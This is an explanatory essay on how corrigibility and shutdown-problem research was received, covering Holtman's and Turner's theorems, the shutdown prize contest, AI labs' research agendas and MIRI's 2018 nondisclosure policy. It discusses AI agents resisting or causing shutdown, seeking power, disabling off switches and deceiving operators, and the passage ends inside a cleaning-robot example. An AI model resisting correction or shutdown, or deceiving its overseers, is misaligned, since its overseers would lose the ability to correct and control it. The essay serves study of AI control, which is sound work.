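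Attention was uneven, but the evidence for why is thin. Turner had the larger audience on the site, and his subject could be summed up in a striking sentence: most goals lead an agent to seek power. He kept that audience even though he later took back much of the emphasis he had placed on his results about optimal policies. Holtman offered solutions to a problem that many members thought was unsolved, which invites scepticism more than votes. The scores also cannot show whether an equally good theorem by an unknown author would have done as badly, because there is no such pair of posts to compare.

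### Holtman's testimony

Holtman has commented several times on how few people read his work. When other members began to call the 2019 paper "Holtman's neglected result", he replied that he could not fully fault the world for neglecting it, because it was full of dense mathematics. He was somewhat more upset about the neglect of two follow-up papers, which presented the same results more accessibly. One of them is the counted paper on counterfactual planning.

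He has a stake in the matter, so his account deserves some skepticism, but he doesn't blame only the readers. In a comment under the contest announcement, he advised people not to start with the 2019 paper, and perhaps not to read it at all, and recommended the later one on counterfactual planning.

The thread under Holtman's 2021 survey supports him on one point. Yudkowsky, who had worked on corrigibility for years, wrote there that he had not seen Holtman's 2019 paper before, though it had been public for about eighteen months, and that he would be very surprised if it did what its abstract claimed. Turner agreed about the abstract and raised several objections after reading about six pages, mainly that the paper proves a formal property that may correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations, while the abstract suggests something much stronger. Holtman answered that his paper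 proves six defined properties under stated conditions, as mathematical papers normally do, and that nobody could deliver the perfect guarantee his critics seemed to expect.

### The contest and the argument about existing proofs

The dispute became most explicit in late 2022, when AI Alignment Awards offered prizes of up to $100,000 for progress on the shutdown problem or on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The organisers wrote that they knew of only a handful of serious attempts at these problems, and they mainly hoped to reach people who had never done alignment research. They asked entrants working on shutdown to explain how their ideas met the core challenges in the 2015 *Corrigibility* paper.

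Holtman welcomed the contest because almost nobody was working on corrigibility, but he disagreed with its premise. He distinguished the technical problem of inventing methods that make AI more corrigible from the policy problem of forcing the people who deploy AI to use them. He considered the technical problem mostly solved, even for AGI, and wanted essays on policy. He wrote that several papers already described methods backed by proofs, but that "almost nobody wants to read or talk about" them in the online community, where people preferred to argue over speculative proposals in ordinary language.

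When a reader asked for links, Holtman listed ten papers, three of them his own, but said he had not searched the literature thoroughly since 2019. Only three of the ten were counted papers, two of his own and Langlois and Everitt's study of learning under overrides. He left out both of Turner's papers and the other four diagram papers, which analyse incentives but mostly do not construct a corrigible agent. Even someone complaining about neglect therefore left out most of the counted papers, though he was answering a narrower question than the papers' full coverage of shutdown.

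Two readers replied at length. One, whom Holtman addressed as Simon, doubted that the problem was solved in the sense that mattered to him. He thought a very capable AGI would have to search for ways to reach goals, and that the open question was how to make such a search corrigible. In his view, building an agent that is corrigible because it does not pursue goals would not settle that question. He had time for one paper and asked which was the strongest. Holtman suggested *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, because it was the most accessible and its agents do not fit the usual picture of a goal-seeker.

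The other reader had finished less than half of the 2019 paper. He took it to be a mathematical solution to a toy problem, which he called a big deal if it held up, since MIRI had failed to solve the same version. But he found "mostly solved" misleading as a description of real systems, because he thought the hard part of alignment was how a training procedure shapes the resulting model, which a good utility function on paper does not settle. He also asked how the result fit with MIRI's supposed proofs that corrigibility was impossible. Holtman replied that MIRI had no such proofs and that the 2015 paper shows only that one approach fails. He remained optimistic, but conceded that people could only speculate about real AGI before it existed.

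Holtman also volunteered to be a judge, but the final judges were Richard Ngo, John Wentworth and Nate Soares, first author on the 2015 paper. The contest drew 118 submissions across the two problems. AI Alignment Awards published the results in July 2023. Seven submissions won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, four of them for work on shutdown.

The largest prize went to Elliott Thornley for a heavily formal entry. He proved two theorems, more general than those of Soares and his co-authors, which roughly imply that more useful agents try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button in more situations. He proposes training agents that have no preference between outcomes in which the button is pressed at different times. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a proof that two attractive rules for an agent cannot both hold. The first is that if two actions carry the same chance of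 shutdown, the agent should take the one with the higher expected value. The second is that if one action does better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent should take it, whatever its effect on the chance of shutdown. Snyder shows the conflict using four actions with made-up values.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
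|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 8 | 1.7 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 7 | 6.3 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

By the rule about equal chances, the agent prefers A to B and C to D. By the other rule, it prefers B to C, because 1 is greater than 0 and 8 is greater than 7, and D to A, because 11 is greater than 10 and 1 is greater than 0. Its preferences are therefore circular. Snyder stressed that this does not make the shutdown problem unsolvable, but it does mean that any solution has to give up one of the rules. Soares recommended using the result to examine proposals by asking which rule each one gives up and why. One could ask the same question about Holtman's designs.

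None of the published summaries of the seven winning entries mentions a counted paper. Since the organisers had told entrants to address the 2015 paper, this is only weak evidence that the entrants didn't know the later work. The results do show that a heavily mathematical entry could win the top prize in this community, and that the winner started from the 2015 paper. The first reply to the results, on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended *Human Control*, the 2023 sequel to the diagram papers, to anyone thinking about corrigibility. The commenter had co-written it, so the reply does not count as uptake.

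### Whether readers missed the proofs or found them wanting

Up to the end of 2022, most people who commented on Holtman's proofs had not read them. Yudkowsky had not seen the 2019 paper, Turner had read about six pages, Simon had read nothing yet, and the second reader in the contest thread had stopped before the middle. Their doubts came from the abstract, Holtman's summary, or a belief that the problem was too hard for such a paper to solve. It is therefore fairer to say that the proofs were missed in that period.

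Some readers later looked more closely and still objected. One spent an hour or two on the 2019 paper and concluded that it did not solve corrigibility. To meet his own sixth demand, Holtman also rewards the agent for preserving the equipment it needs to shut down. The reader argued that this extra reward raises the value of shutting down while the balancing figure stays the same, which gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose that carrying on is worth 100 points to the agent and shutting down is worth 40, so that the balancing figure is 60. If the extra reward raises the value of shutting down to 50, a press is worth 110, which is more than carrying on. Holtman replied that the extra reward creates no such incentive, because the incentive would have shown up in his simulations and made his proof impossible.

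In another thread, a critic called Holtman's version of the problem substantially worse than MIRI's because it added many time steps and assumed that the agent can observe everything, without clarifying the central difficulty. The critic declined to spend a day or two simplifying the paper and instead proposed a small test based on the car factory. The agent chooses once, at the start, between a machine that always builds petrol cars and one that switches to electric cars when people press the button. The critic expected one version of Holtman's agent to prefer the machine that ignores the button, which would break the requirement that an agent build only agents that also obey the button.

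These objections are specific enough to check, and a careful check would take days rather than months. But neither critic claimed to have worked through the whole 35-page paper, and one was only predicting what a calculation would show. The comments show that several capable people gave the paper an hour or two, found reasons to doubt it, and judged that it was not worth reading in full, but they do not establish that the proofs are wrong. This rejection concerned mainly Holtman's work. The claims in the diagram papers were more limited, and there is no comparable dispute over them. The one post on the list by their authors drew no objections.

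Readers and authors also disagreed about what would count as a solution. By the 2015 definition, Holtman could reasonably say he had proved most of what was asked, under stated conditions. Simon and the second reader in the contest thread wanted an explanation of how to train such an agent. Someone with that view could find no mistake in any of the proofs and still think the problem was open, so more readers would not necessarily have produced more agreement.

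Funding for corrigibility research has since become easier to find. The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) announced more than $100,000 in prizes for research done that year, with $40,000 to be awarded at the end of September and at least $60,000 in December. Researchers do not have to apply, because the organiser looks for candidates on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and arXiv, among other places. The fund is less likely to reward work that presents corrigibility as safe and under control, on the grounds that such work might create a false sense of security.

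## Checking laboratories' research plans

One version of the complaint about neglect is that work on shutdown is missing from the research plans of the leading AI laboratories. These plans show where a laboratory meant to put its staff, whereas citations and forum posts show what individual researchers noticed. Checking whether the work is missing takes more than searching the plans for the word "shutdown".

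### A scale for reading plans

A laboratory's research plan can show four degrees of interest in a topic, labeled here as named, cited, staffed and used. The plan can name the topic as an area of work, cite papers on it, assign people to it, or describe a decision about a real system that the results changed, such as the choice of a training method. Naming a topic takes only a sentence, while staffing it requires salaries and changing a decision may delay or weaken a product. A plan can also skip a degree, since plans often cite a paper in passing without naming its subject as an area of work.

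The first of the nine counted papers came out in February 2019, so a research plan from before then can show that a laboratory was interested in the shutdown problem, but not that it used the papers.

A research plan that doesn't mention shutdown is weak evidence that nobody at the organisation worked on it. Most plans are short and may leave out two or three people doing theory. Suppose a reader thinks a laboratory is equally likely to have such a group or not, and that a laboratory with one would mention it in a short plan three times in ten. After reading a plan with no mention, the reader should lower the probability that the group exists only from 50 to 41 per cent (0.35 ÷ 0.85). If laboratories with such groups mentioned them nine times in ten, the probability would fall to 9 per cent. An omission from a long, detailed agenda is therefore much stronger evidence than an omission from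 a blog post.

Plans also go out of date. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic describes its plans as short-term bets that it has little attachment to and expects to change as it learns more.

### MIRI's plans, 2014 to 2018

MIRI announced the earliest of these plans in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (December 2014). The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), proposes six research topics. Four concern how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, and one concerns how an agent could learn good goals. The last, error-tolerant design, concerns how to correct an agent after its designers have made a mistake.

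Soares and Fallenstein list corrigibility as an open problem under error-tolerant design. They ask what sort of reasoning would reflect that an agent is incomplete and may be dangerously flawed. The shutdown problem is their toy version of this question, and they hoped that studying it would yield insights that generalise. They also explain why two obvious fixes fail. An agent that is unsure of its values and learns them from people would still have an incentive to resist changes to its learning method, even if that method were flawed. An agent penalised for manipulation would have an incentive to find behaviour just outside the designers' definition of manipulation.

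They preferred topics that few others were studying, so the lack of attention elsewhere was part of the case for including corrigibility. They also wanted topics that people could not safely hand over to AI systems. Their example was corrigibility, because designers can hardly rely on an agent to solve that problem if it has incentives to deceive them.

In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a second programme, closer to ordinary machine learning. Half of its team (three people) would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. The agenda followed in July, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) listed its eight problems. The eighth was "averting instrumental incentives", which means designing systems that have no default incentive to deceive their operators or compete for resources.

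Taylor and three co-authors (2016) begin their agenda with Steve Omohundro's argument that most objectives give a capable agent reasons to protect its goals, avoid destruction and acquire resources. They then show how hard it is to write an objective without this effect. A reward for shutting down can lead a system to seek shutdown, as in Holtman's factory. A system that defers to people because it is unsure of its goal, like the robot in *The Off-Switch Game*, regains the usual incentives once it becomes confident of a wrong goal. Their example is a system that wrongly concludes that people value only the sensation of pleasure, and gathers resources to put as many people as possible on opiates.

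Taylor and her co-authors cite the 2015 *Corrigibility* paper and Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption, and judge that both have major shortcomings. They ask for a way to combine two objectives so that the agent has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch between them, has an incentive to keep the switch working, and has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switch. They knew of no solution. Holtman's 2019 paper aims at the first two properties, using a balancing figure and an extra reward for preserving the shutdown equipment. It therefore addresses part of a problem that MIRI had put in writing three years earlier.

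The 2016 plan barely reaches the staffed degree. If three people divided their time evenly among eight problems, each problem got about 0.4 of one person's time (3 ÷ 8).

MIRI also compared its agendas with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google Brain. In MIRI's chart of matching topics, averting instrumental incentives has no counterpart in *Concrete Problems*. MIRI said this was because Amodei, Olah and their co-authors had started with the long-term problems that apply most directly to existing systems. Shutdown incentives were therefore missing from an influential plan for practical safety research almost three years before the first counted paper.

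By early 2018 corrigibility was one of four central problems in a broader category that MIRI called robust delegation. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*, Scott Garrabrant forecast the year's progress in each category on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). He also gave the scores for earlier years under the old categories, which included error tolerance and Vingean reflection (how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself). The table gives MIRI's rating of its actual progress, with its forecast in brackets.

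| Category | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust delegation (merged category) | 3 (3) | 4 (3) | 4 (1) | (2) |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | (2) |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (1) | (2) |

The merged category's high scores come from Vingean reflection. MIRI expected modest progress on error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016, and rated its progress as limited both times. The organisation that had posed the shutdown problem was therefore making little progress on it before any of the counted papers existed. Neither of the two examples of recent work that MIRI listed under robust delegation is about shutdown. The 2016 agenda no longer had its own category either, and MIRI planned to file some of the progress on that agenda's problems under "other".

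The ratings leave out research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon. From November 2018, MIRI kept its results internal by default, so if it later said nothing about a topic, that is even weaker evidence than usual that it wasn't working on it.

### Plans from the years of the counted papers

In *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, posted on LessWrong in September 2018, the DeepMind researcher Vika announced the laboratory's safety blog. The blog's first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, sorted safety problems into specification (giving a system the right objective), robustness (keeping it safe when conditions change) and assurance (being able to monitor and control it). An off switch fits most naturally under assurance, but the three categories are too broad to show whether anyone at DeepMind was working on the incentives around an off switch.

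Seven of the nine counted papers were public by September 2021, when Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a roadmap for making machine learning safer. The four authors came from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, so the roadmap is not one laboratory's plan, but it shows what researchers close to the laboratories considered important. Its four parts cover robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems around AI. Shutdown comes up in one sentence near the end of the alignment part, where Hendrycks and his co-authors write that unintended goals such as self-preservation and power-seeking sometimes emerge in systems, and suggest that researchers try to detect and reduce them. They cite *The Off-Switch Game* for self-preservation and what appears to be Turner's 2019 paper for power-seeking. That would be uptake by outsiders, but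 only a passing mention in a paper with more than 200 references.

OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research* in August 2022, when all nine papers were public. The plan has three parts: training models on human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and training models to do alignment research. It does not mention shutdown, corrigibility or any of the incentive papers. OpenAI already had results from training on human feedback. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to those of an ordinary language model a hundred times its size, and the extra training had used less than 2 per cent of the computing power spent on GPT-3's original training.

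OpenAI's reasoning also explains the omission. The company wrote that language models that have had only their initial training "aren't independent agents" and so do not pursue goals of their own. If that is right, such a model has no incentive to resist being switched off, and a theorem about such incentives does not apply to it. The premise no longer holds once someone turns the models into agents.

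The third part of OpenAI's plan also conflicts with MIRI's 2014 agenda. OpenAI hoped to hand almost all the intellectual work of alignment research to AI systems, while Soares and Fallenstein had singled out corrigibility as work that people cannot safely hand over. OpenAI argued that checking research is easier than producing it, and that a system needs only human-level skill in the relevant areas to be useful. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI systems will be good enough to help with the research before they have reasons to deceive the people checking it. OpenAI conceded that the least capable models that could help might already be too dangerous.

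Anthropic's *Core views*, from March 2023, names six research areas:

- mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what computations a network performs
- scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people struggle to judge
- rewarding a system for its process rather than its results
- how models generalise from their training
- tests for dangerous behaviour
- effects on society

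None of the six is about shutdown or formal incentives. The word "corrigible" appears once, in a remark that certain training methods make AI systems more honest and corrigible. Power-seeking is mentioned as an example of behaviour Anthropic wants to be able to detect.

One of the six areas does share the counted papers' aim. Anthropic argues that if people judge each step a system takes, rather than the final result, they can give negative feedback whenever it gathers resources or deceives someone, so training should not reward those habits. This is an informal argument for removing an instrumental incentive, and it does not use the theory of such incentives. Anthropic also explained why it preferred experiments. It accepted that theory has a place in safety research, but thought researchers without evidence from real systems could easily fixate on problems that never arise and miss large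 ones that do.

These omissions probably reflect a choice rather than ignorance of the problem. John Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems* in 2016, the 2021 roadmap that mentions self-preservation, and OpenAI's 2022 statement. Taylor and her co-authors thanked Amodei and Olah, who later helped found Anthropic, for ideas that went into MIRI's 2016 agenda. This doesn't show that they had read the counted papers, but the question those papers address was not new to them.

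The next table rates all seven documents on the scale. It omits the last degree, "used", because none of the documents describes a result about shutdown or incentives that changed a decision about a real system.

| Date | Document | Named as an area | Papers cited | People assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein, for MIRI | yes, as an open problem | earlier work only | not stated |
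| July 2016 | Taylor, for MIRI | yes, one of eight problems | earlier work only | three, across all eight |
| Early 2018 | MIRI | yes, within robust delegation | the 2015 paper | not stated |
| September 2018 | Vika, for DeepMind | headings too broad to tell | none | not stated |
| September 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues | no, one sentence | *The Off-Switch Game* and apparently Turner's 2019 paper | does not apply |
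| August 2022 | OpenAI | no | none | none |
| March 2023 | Anthropic | no, passing mentions | none | none |

From the table alone, interest in shutdown seems to have been confined to MIRI and to have faded before the theorems arrived.

### DeepMind and the Causal Incentives Working Group

That reading is wrong about DeepMind. Ortega co-wrote both the 2018 post with the three headings and the first counted paper, which appeared about five months later. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, co-wrote that paper, its 2020 successor and *Agent Incentives*. Everitt was also at DeepMind when he and Carey founded their working group in late 2020. FHI credited the group, now called the Causal Incentives Working Group, with four papers in its early period. Two are counted papers, and the others are *Reward tampering* and a study of games with several agents.

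The Causal Incentives Working Group produced a lot of research for a small theoretical programme. In April 2025 its website listed 20 papers, including all five of the counted papers that use causal influence diagrams. The group marks two of the 20 as superseded early versions. Three papers date from before 2021, five from 2021, four from 2022, six from 2023 and two from 2024. The venues include AAAI, NeurIPS and ICLR, three of the largest conferences in the field. A paper on agents with imperfect memory won a best paper award in 2023, and one arguing that robust agents must learn causal models received an honourable mention for ICLR's outstanding paper award in 2024. The group also released PyCID, a free software package for analysing the diagrams, so other researchers could use the method without working through the proofs.

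DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, employed some of the people who proved the theorems and let them publish, and one of its founders was a co-author. This is strong evidence against the claim that the laboratories ignored the subject. DeepMind reaches the staffed degree on the scale, although nothing in the 2018 announcement indicates this.

It is hard to say how much staff time this represents. The group is a collaboration across institutions, not a department of DeepMind, and its website invites people working on related topics to contact Everitt and join its meetings. Its members also applied causal models to fairness, deception, harm and decision theory. The site's descriptions mention corrigibility for only one of the 20 papers, *Human Control*. DeepMind's support is also not uptake in the strict sense, which would mean that a different team at DeepMind, such as one building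 a product, used the theory in its own work. The people using the results were mostly the people who had proved them.

The group's account of its methods helps explain why that would be difficult. Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate the theory with Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast. His diagram shows that his decision responds to the forecast and not to whether the newspaper arrived, but it cannot show whether he responds sensibly. For a system with an off button, the same kind of analysis can show that the best policy reacts to a press, but that reaction might be to switch off or to run away. Everitt and his co-authors list designing incentives for appropriate responses as future work.

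They also describe a common training method that the single-decision theory does not fit. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions and the critic scores them. The actor aims only for a good score, and no path in the diagram runs from its action through the state of the world to that score, so by the single-decision test it has no instrumental control incentive over the world. But the critic learns to predict the reward that actions really bring, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the world to get more reward. An engineer who relied on the single-decision test would get the wrong answer about such a system.

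Everitt and his co-authors list several practical training methods that remove the control incentive, including path-specific objectives and decoupled approval. They do not name a product whose developers adopted one because of the theory. Companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a training method, so such a case could exist without a public record.

At least one laboratory worked on the subject after 2020, so "absent from laboratory agendas" is accurate only in narrower senses. OpenAI and Anthropic did not make it an area of work in their main public statements, and none of the seven documents shows the theorems influencing a real system. The records are too thin to show much about what happened inside the companies.

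### Recent plans and Harms's claim

In its more recent account of its safety work, DeepMind emphasizes other research. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the account, the "big bets" for 2023 and 2024 included amplified oversight, which aims to produce correct training signals even for work that people find hard to judge. A separate team tests models for dangerous capabilities. The working group kept publishing in those years, and Everitt co-authored both of its 2024 papers, so the causal research continued alongside these larger efforts.

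A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog described an approach in which developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, and audit it at several points with many different methods. If they find signs of misalignment, they try to identify the cause quickly, then rewind the training and try again. This requires corrigibility in practice, because the developers must be able to rewind a model that might prefer otherwise. The approach aims to catch misalignment early, whereas the counted papers try to show in advance that a design gives the system no reason to resist.

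Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has claimed that almost nobody works full-time on corrigibility, and Holtman made a similar complaint in 2022. Both work on the subject, so they have a reason to want more colleagues, but they also have a good idea of how many there are. Research plans list topics rather than hours, so they cannot confirm the claim, but their contents are consistent with it. MIRI's 2016 plan assigns staff most clearly, giving eight problems to three people. The Causal Incentives Working Group has produced far more work, but it is a part-time collaboration and most of its papers concern other questions.

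Harms is probably right if corrigibility research means finding a design that provably accepts correction. If it also includes training and auditing existing models so that people can correct them, many of the staff who carry out Anthropic's plan are already working on it.

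## MIRI's 2018 decision on publishing

In November 2018, three months before the first of the counted papers appeared, MIRI announced that it would stop publishing most of its results. One explanation for the papers' low uptake is that MIRI, which had posed the shutdown problem and was best placed to read, criticise, extend and perhaps fund them, was by then publishing little.

### The November 2018 statement

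Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the policy in a post titled *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because the release promised a specific safety benefit. The post also described a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017 and did not plan to explain in technical detail any time soon. The programme mainly aimed to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments, so that people could understand the resulting systems from the start.

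One reason for the decision was that Soares thought AGI could cause a catastrophe, did not know how much time remained, and wanted his staff to do research rather than write it up. He also doubted that outsiders would gain much from the work yet. MIRI's goal was what he called deconfusion, or becoming able to think about a topic without talking nonsense. He compared its current work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could safely skip until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

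Soares also worried that safety research might help people build more powerful AI. He gave interval arithmetic as an example of a result that carries little such risk. It replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, which makes the answer more trustworthy but the calculation no faster. Probability theory, his other example, cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, so he preferred to wait before publishing them.

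The remaining reason was that MIRI's staff had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous, because checking each one took effort. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. The new policy let them think of an idea first and judge its safety later.

MIRI's worry about advancing capabilities gave it little cause to withhold a theorem about when an agent resists an off switch, since it is hard to see how such a theorem would make a system more capable. Its concerns about speed and focus still applied in full, because writing up any result takes time.

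Soares conceded five drawbacks: MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, give less help to researchers elsewhere, get less feedback from them, find it harder to raise money, and bear the social and practical burden of keeping secrets. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He was not very worried about giving outside researchers less help, the drawback that matters most for the counted papers. MIRI would work to offset the damage to recruitment, and he expected it to bear the other three more or less in full.

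He also said plainly that MIRI aimed to make progress on the alignment problem, not to persuade machine learning researchers or build up the field. He estimated that most work motivated by concern about AGI was already outreach of some kind, and he thought MIRI was better at research. MIRI still intended to fund, or help find funding for, any deep and truly new idea in alignment.

### Whether MIRI was still working on shutdown

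MIRI was doing only a little work on shutdown in 2018. Soares listed corrigibility among the problems MIRI had helped to state in the past. The older programme that included it was still a major focus, but he described that programme in terms of embedded agency, the study of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. MIRI had made little progress on error tolerance by its own ratings, and Jessica Taylor, first author of the 2016 agenda, had left by the end of 2017. These signs of decline all predate the policy.

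The latest MIRI paper directly on the subject was Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a response to *The Off-Switch Game*. Carey argued that a robot can lose its reason to defer to its human if its designers give it a badly wrong model of human values, such as one that assigns zero probability to the truth.

Carey is also the main link between MIRI and the counted papers, none of which lists MIRI as an author's affiliation. According to a 2016 MIRI newsletter, he joined that year as an assistant research fellow on its machine learning team. He later co-wrote three of the five diagram papers and founded the Causal Incentives Working Group with Everitt. Work on the subject therefore continued after MIRI's interest faded, and at least one of its researchers took it up elsewhere with collaborators who published.

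### What stayed public

MIRI (2018) reported the new policy in its November newsletter and listed *Addressing Three Problems with Counterfactual Corrigibility*, published in the same month as the announcement, among the new alignment posts. Under counterfactual corrigibility, the agent considers each instruction it might receive, such as a press of the button or no press, and makes sure that it would pursue the matching goal if someone altered the world so that the instruction arrived. The post amends this scheme so that the agent no longer accepts bad bets or defends itself against backup safeguards. It finds that the amended agent can be overconfident about the state of the button, and proposes a further version to fix all three faults. The post defines the agent on a causal graph, which the first counted paper also used three months later.

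MIRI also continued to publish work from its older programme. It had just released the full series of posts on embedded agency, along with exercises for newcomers. In its appeal to donors that winter, MIRI (2018) promised two larger papers. One appeared in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The other was to contain Soares's solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an agent can trust successors that reason as well as it does. Soares had warned that this paper would be out soon "or, at least, eventually", since he was spending little time on writing. MIRI did not list it among its main write-ups for 2019 or 2020. Soares's solution, which is not about shutdown, is the clearest known case of a result that the policy delayed.

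In practice the policy may also have been looser than it sounds. MIRI (2019) wrote that it kept bureaucracy to a minimum and trusted researchers to judge what was needed, and that Soares thought about nondisclosure similarly. A researcher could probably have released a harmless result on corrigibility.

### Reactions outside MIRI

Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI was the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings. It called the decision the most extreme response yet to worries about dangerous research.

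MIRI's secrecy also created a practical problem for donors. A reviewer who compared AI safety charities every year had expected MIRI to do secret research in addition to its public programmes, and was surprised that almost all of its research was secret. In the reviewer's judgment, MIRI published almost nothing in 2018 apart from a few pieces such as the embedded agency posts. Donors who gave money on trust would invite abuse, but refusing would push researchers to reveal things that should stay private. The reviewer also feared that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive and put newcomers off. The same review listed work on corrigibility under Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Stuart Armstrong and a co-author had published methods for keeping an agent from trying to influence an event such as a button press.

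The statement drew twelve comments on LessWrong, where Bensinger (2018) linked to it in *On MIRI's new research directions*. Ben Pace thought the policy very bad for building a field but sensible for an organisation that cared only about research progress. Donald Hobson said that people who were not yet researchers but might join MIRI in five years would be preparing by reading its work, so he suggested posting rough notes once someone had checked that they were safe.

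Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout and later wrote the power-seeking papers, also commented. He was planning a dissertation on topics that included corrigibility, and said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. Still, he understood the decision and thought it might be beneficial. He continued his research, and his first paper on power-seeking appeared thirteen months later.

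Hobson's argument is the best case for a delayed effect. If fewer people trained on MIRI's ideas after 2018, a shortage of capable readers would appear only around 2021 to 2023, when most of the counted papers needed them. The shutdown contest is some evidence against this, because its top entry built on the 2015 *Corrigibility* paper, which had been public all along. Newcomers could still learn the problem from MIRI's older work. They were less likely to learn what others had since proved about it, but those proofs were public, and MIRI's secrecy applied only to its own research.

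### What became of the private research

MIRI's spending more than tripled while it published less, and within two years its leaders had given up on the research that the policy was mainly meant to protect.

| Year | Spending | MIRI's view of the 2017 programme | Public work closest to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | newly begun | Carey's reply to *The Off-Switch Game* |
| 2018 | about $3.5 million | promising | the post on counterfactual corrigibility |
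| 2019 | about $6 million | slower than expected, but steady | none among its main write-ups |
| 2020 | just over $7.4 million | largely a failure | Armstrong's paper on manipulable learning |

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether it failed because of how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the problem or the theory. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work. In a comment on an appeal for donations by MIRI (2025), an employee speaking personally defended the project as the right bet but said it had produced essentially nothing.

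That verdict covers only part of what MIRI withheld. MIRI also ran other programmes, kept most of their results private by default, and warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole, so unpublished notes on shutdown may exist. An unknown breakthrough is unlikely, however, because MIRI said in its 2024 strategy update that the field had made little progress on alignment compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". By then its priorities were policy and public communication. MIRI (2024) reported in its June newsletter that its leaders had considered giving the team behind the older mathematical programme a new focus or having it continue as an independent group.

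### Lost papers and lost readers

The policy could have reduced attention to the subject if MIRI published fewer papers on it or if MIRI's staff stopped reading other people's papers. The public record gives a fair estimate of the first effect. Between 2015 and 2018 MIRI published about one item a year on shutdown: the 2015 paper, one problem in the 2016 agenda, Carey's paper and the 2018 post. At that rate the policy prevented at most about four items between 2019 and 2022, and probably fewer, since interest was already waning and a similar post had come out under the policy. Four more papers from MIRI might have brought the counted papers some citations, but could hardly have determined whether a field noticed those papers.

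The policy restricted what MIRI's staff released but did not stop them reading or commenting on outside work. MIRI also had a reason to keep up with that work, since it recruited for its older programme among people it met on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Had its staff stopped, the loss of readers could have mattered more, because Soares counted only four teams dedicated to technical alignment in 2018, including MIRI.

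The known cases are mixed evidence for this explanation. Yudkowsky's late discovery of Holtman's 2019 paper fits it, but he then commented on the paper publicly, and Soares later helped judge the shutdown contest. MIRI also worked with people close to the diagram papers. Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, published a 2020 paper on how agents can manipulate their own learning process. His co-authors included Shane Legg of DeepMind, who also co-wrote three of the counted papers.

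Pessimism was another cause of neglect, separate from secrecy. In 2020 MIRI wrote that its research leaders were pessimistic about most alignment proposals from any source, and that their own next steps would probably not resemble what was popular elsewhere. People with that view may skip a paper because they expect its approach to fail. MIRI could still promote an idea when it wanted to, as it did with *Risks from Learned Optimization*. It published the paper under the nondisclosure policy, called it comparable in importance to its embedded agency series, and was delighted with the discussion that followed. MIRI made no similar effort for any result on shutdown.

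Holtman's work met the most neglect and suspicion, as would be expected if the policy had been the main cause. His papers answered MIRI's own 2015 demands and he had no large institution behind him, so the policy should have hurt them most. It should have hurt the diagram papers least, because DeepMind supported several of their authors. But Holtman also worked alone and wrote dense mathematics, and either of those would produce the same pattern even if the policy had no effect.

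A better test would be to count how often MIRI's staff commented on outsiders' technical posts in the two years before and the two years after November 2018. A fall across all subjects would suggest that the policy was the cause, while a fall only in comments about shutdown would suggest a change of interest that had begun by 2017.

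## The mathematics as a barrier

MIRI's secrecy could have affected only the few specialists who followed its work. Another common explanation is that the much larger group of researchers who train and test neural networks could not, or would not, read the proofs. Those who lacked the training needed a plainer account of the results, and those who lacked the time needed a reason to expect the results to be useful. In both cases, the results with the easiest mathematics should have found the most users.

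### One result worked through

The easiest of the main theorems is the test for an instrumental control incentive in *Agent Incentives*. Imagine a cleaning robot in the middle of a job with one decision to make, which is whether to disable its off switch. The diagram has three nodes:

decision → switch still works → task finished

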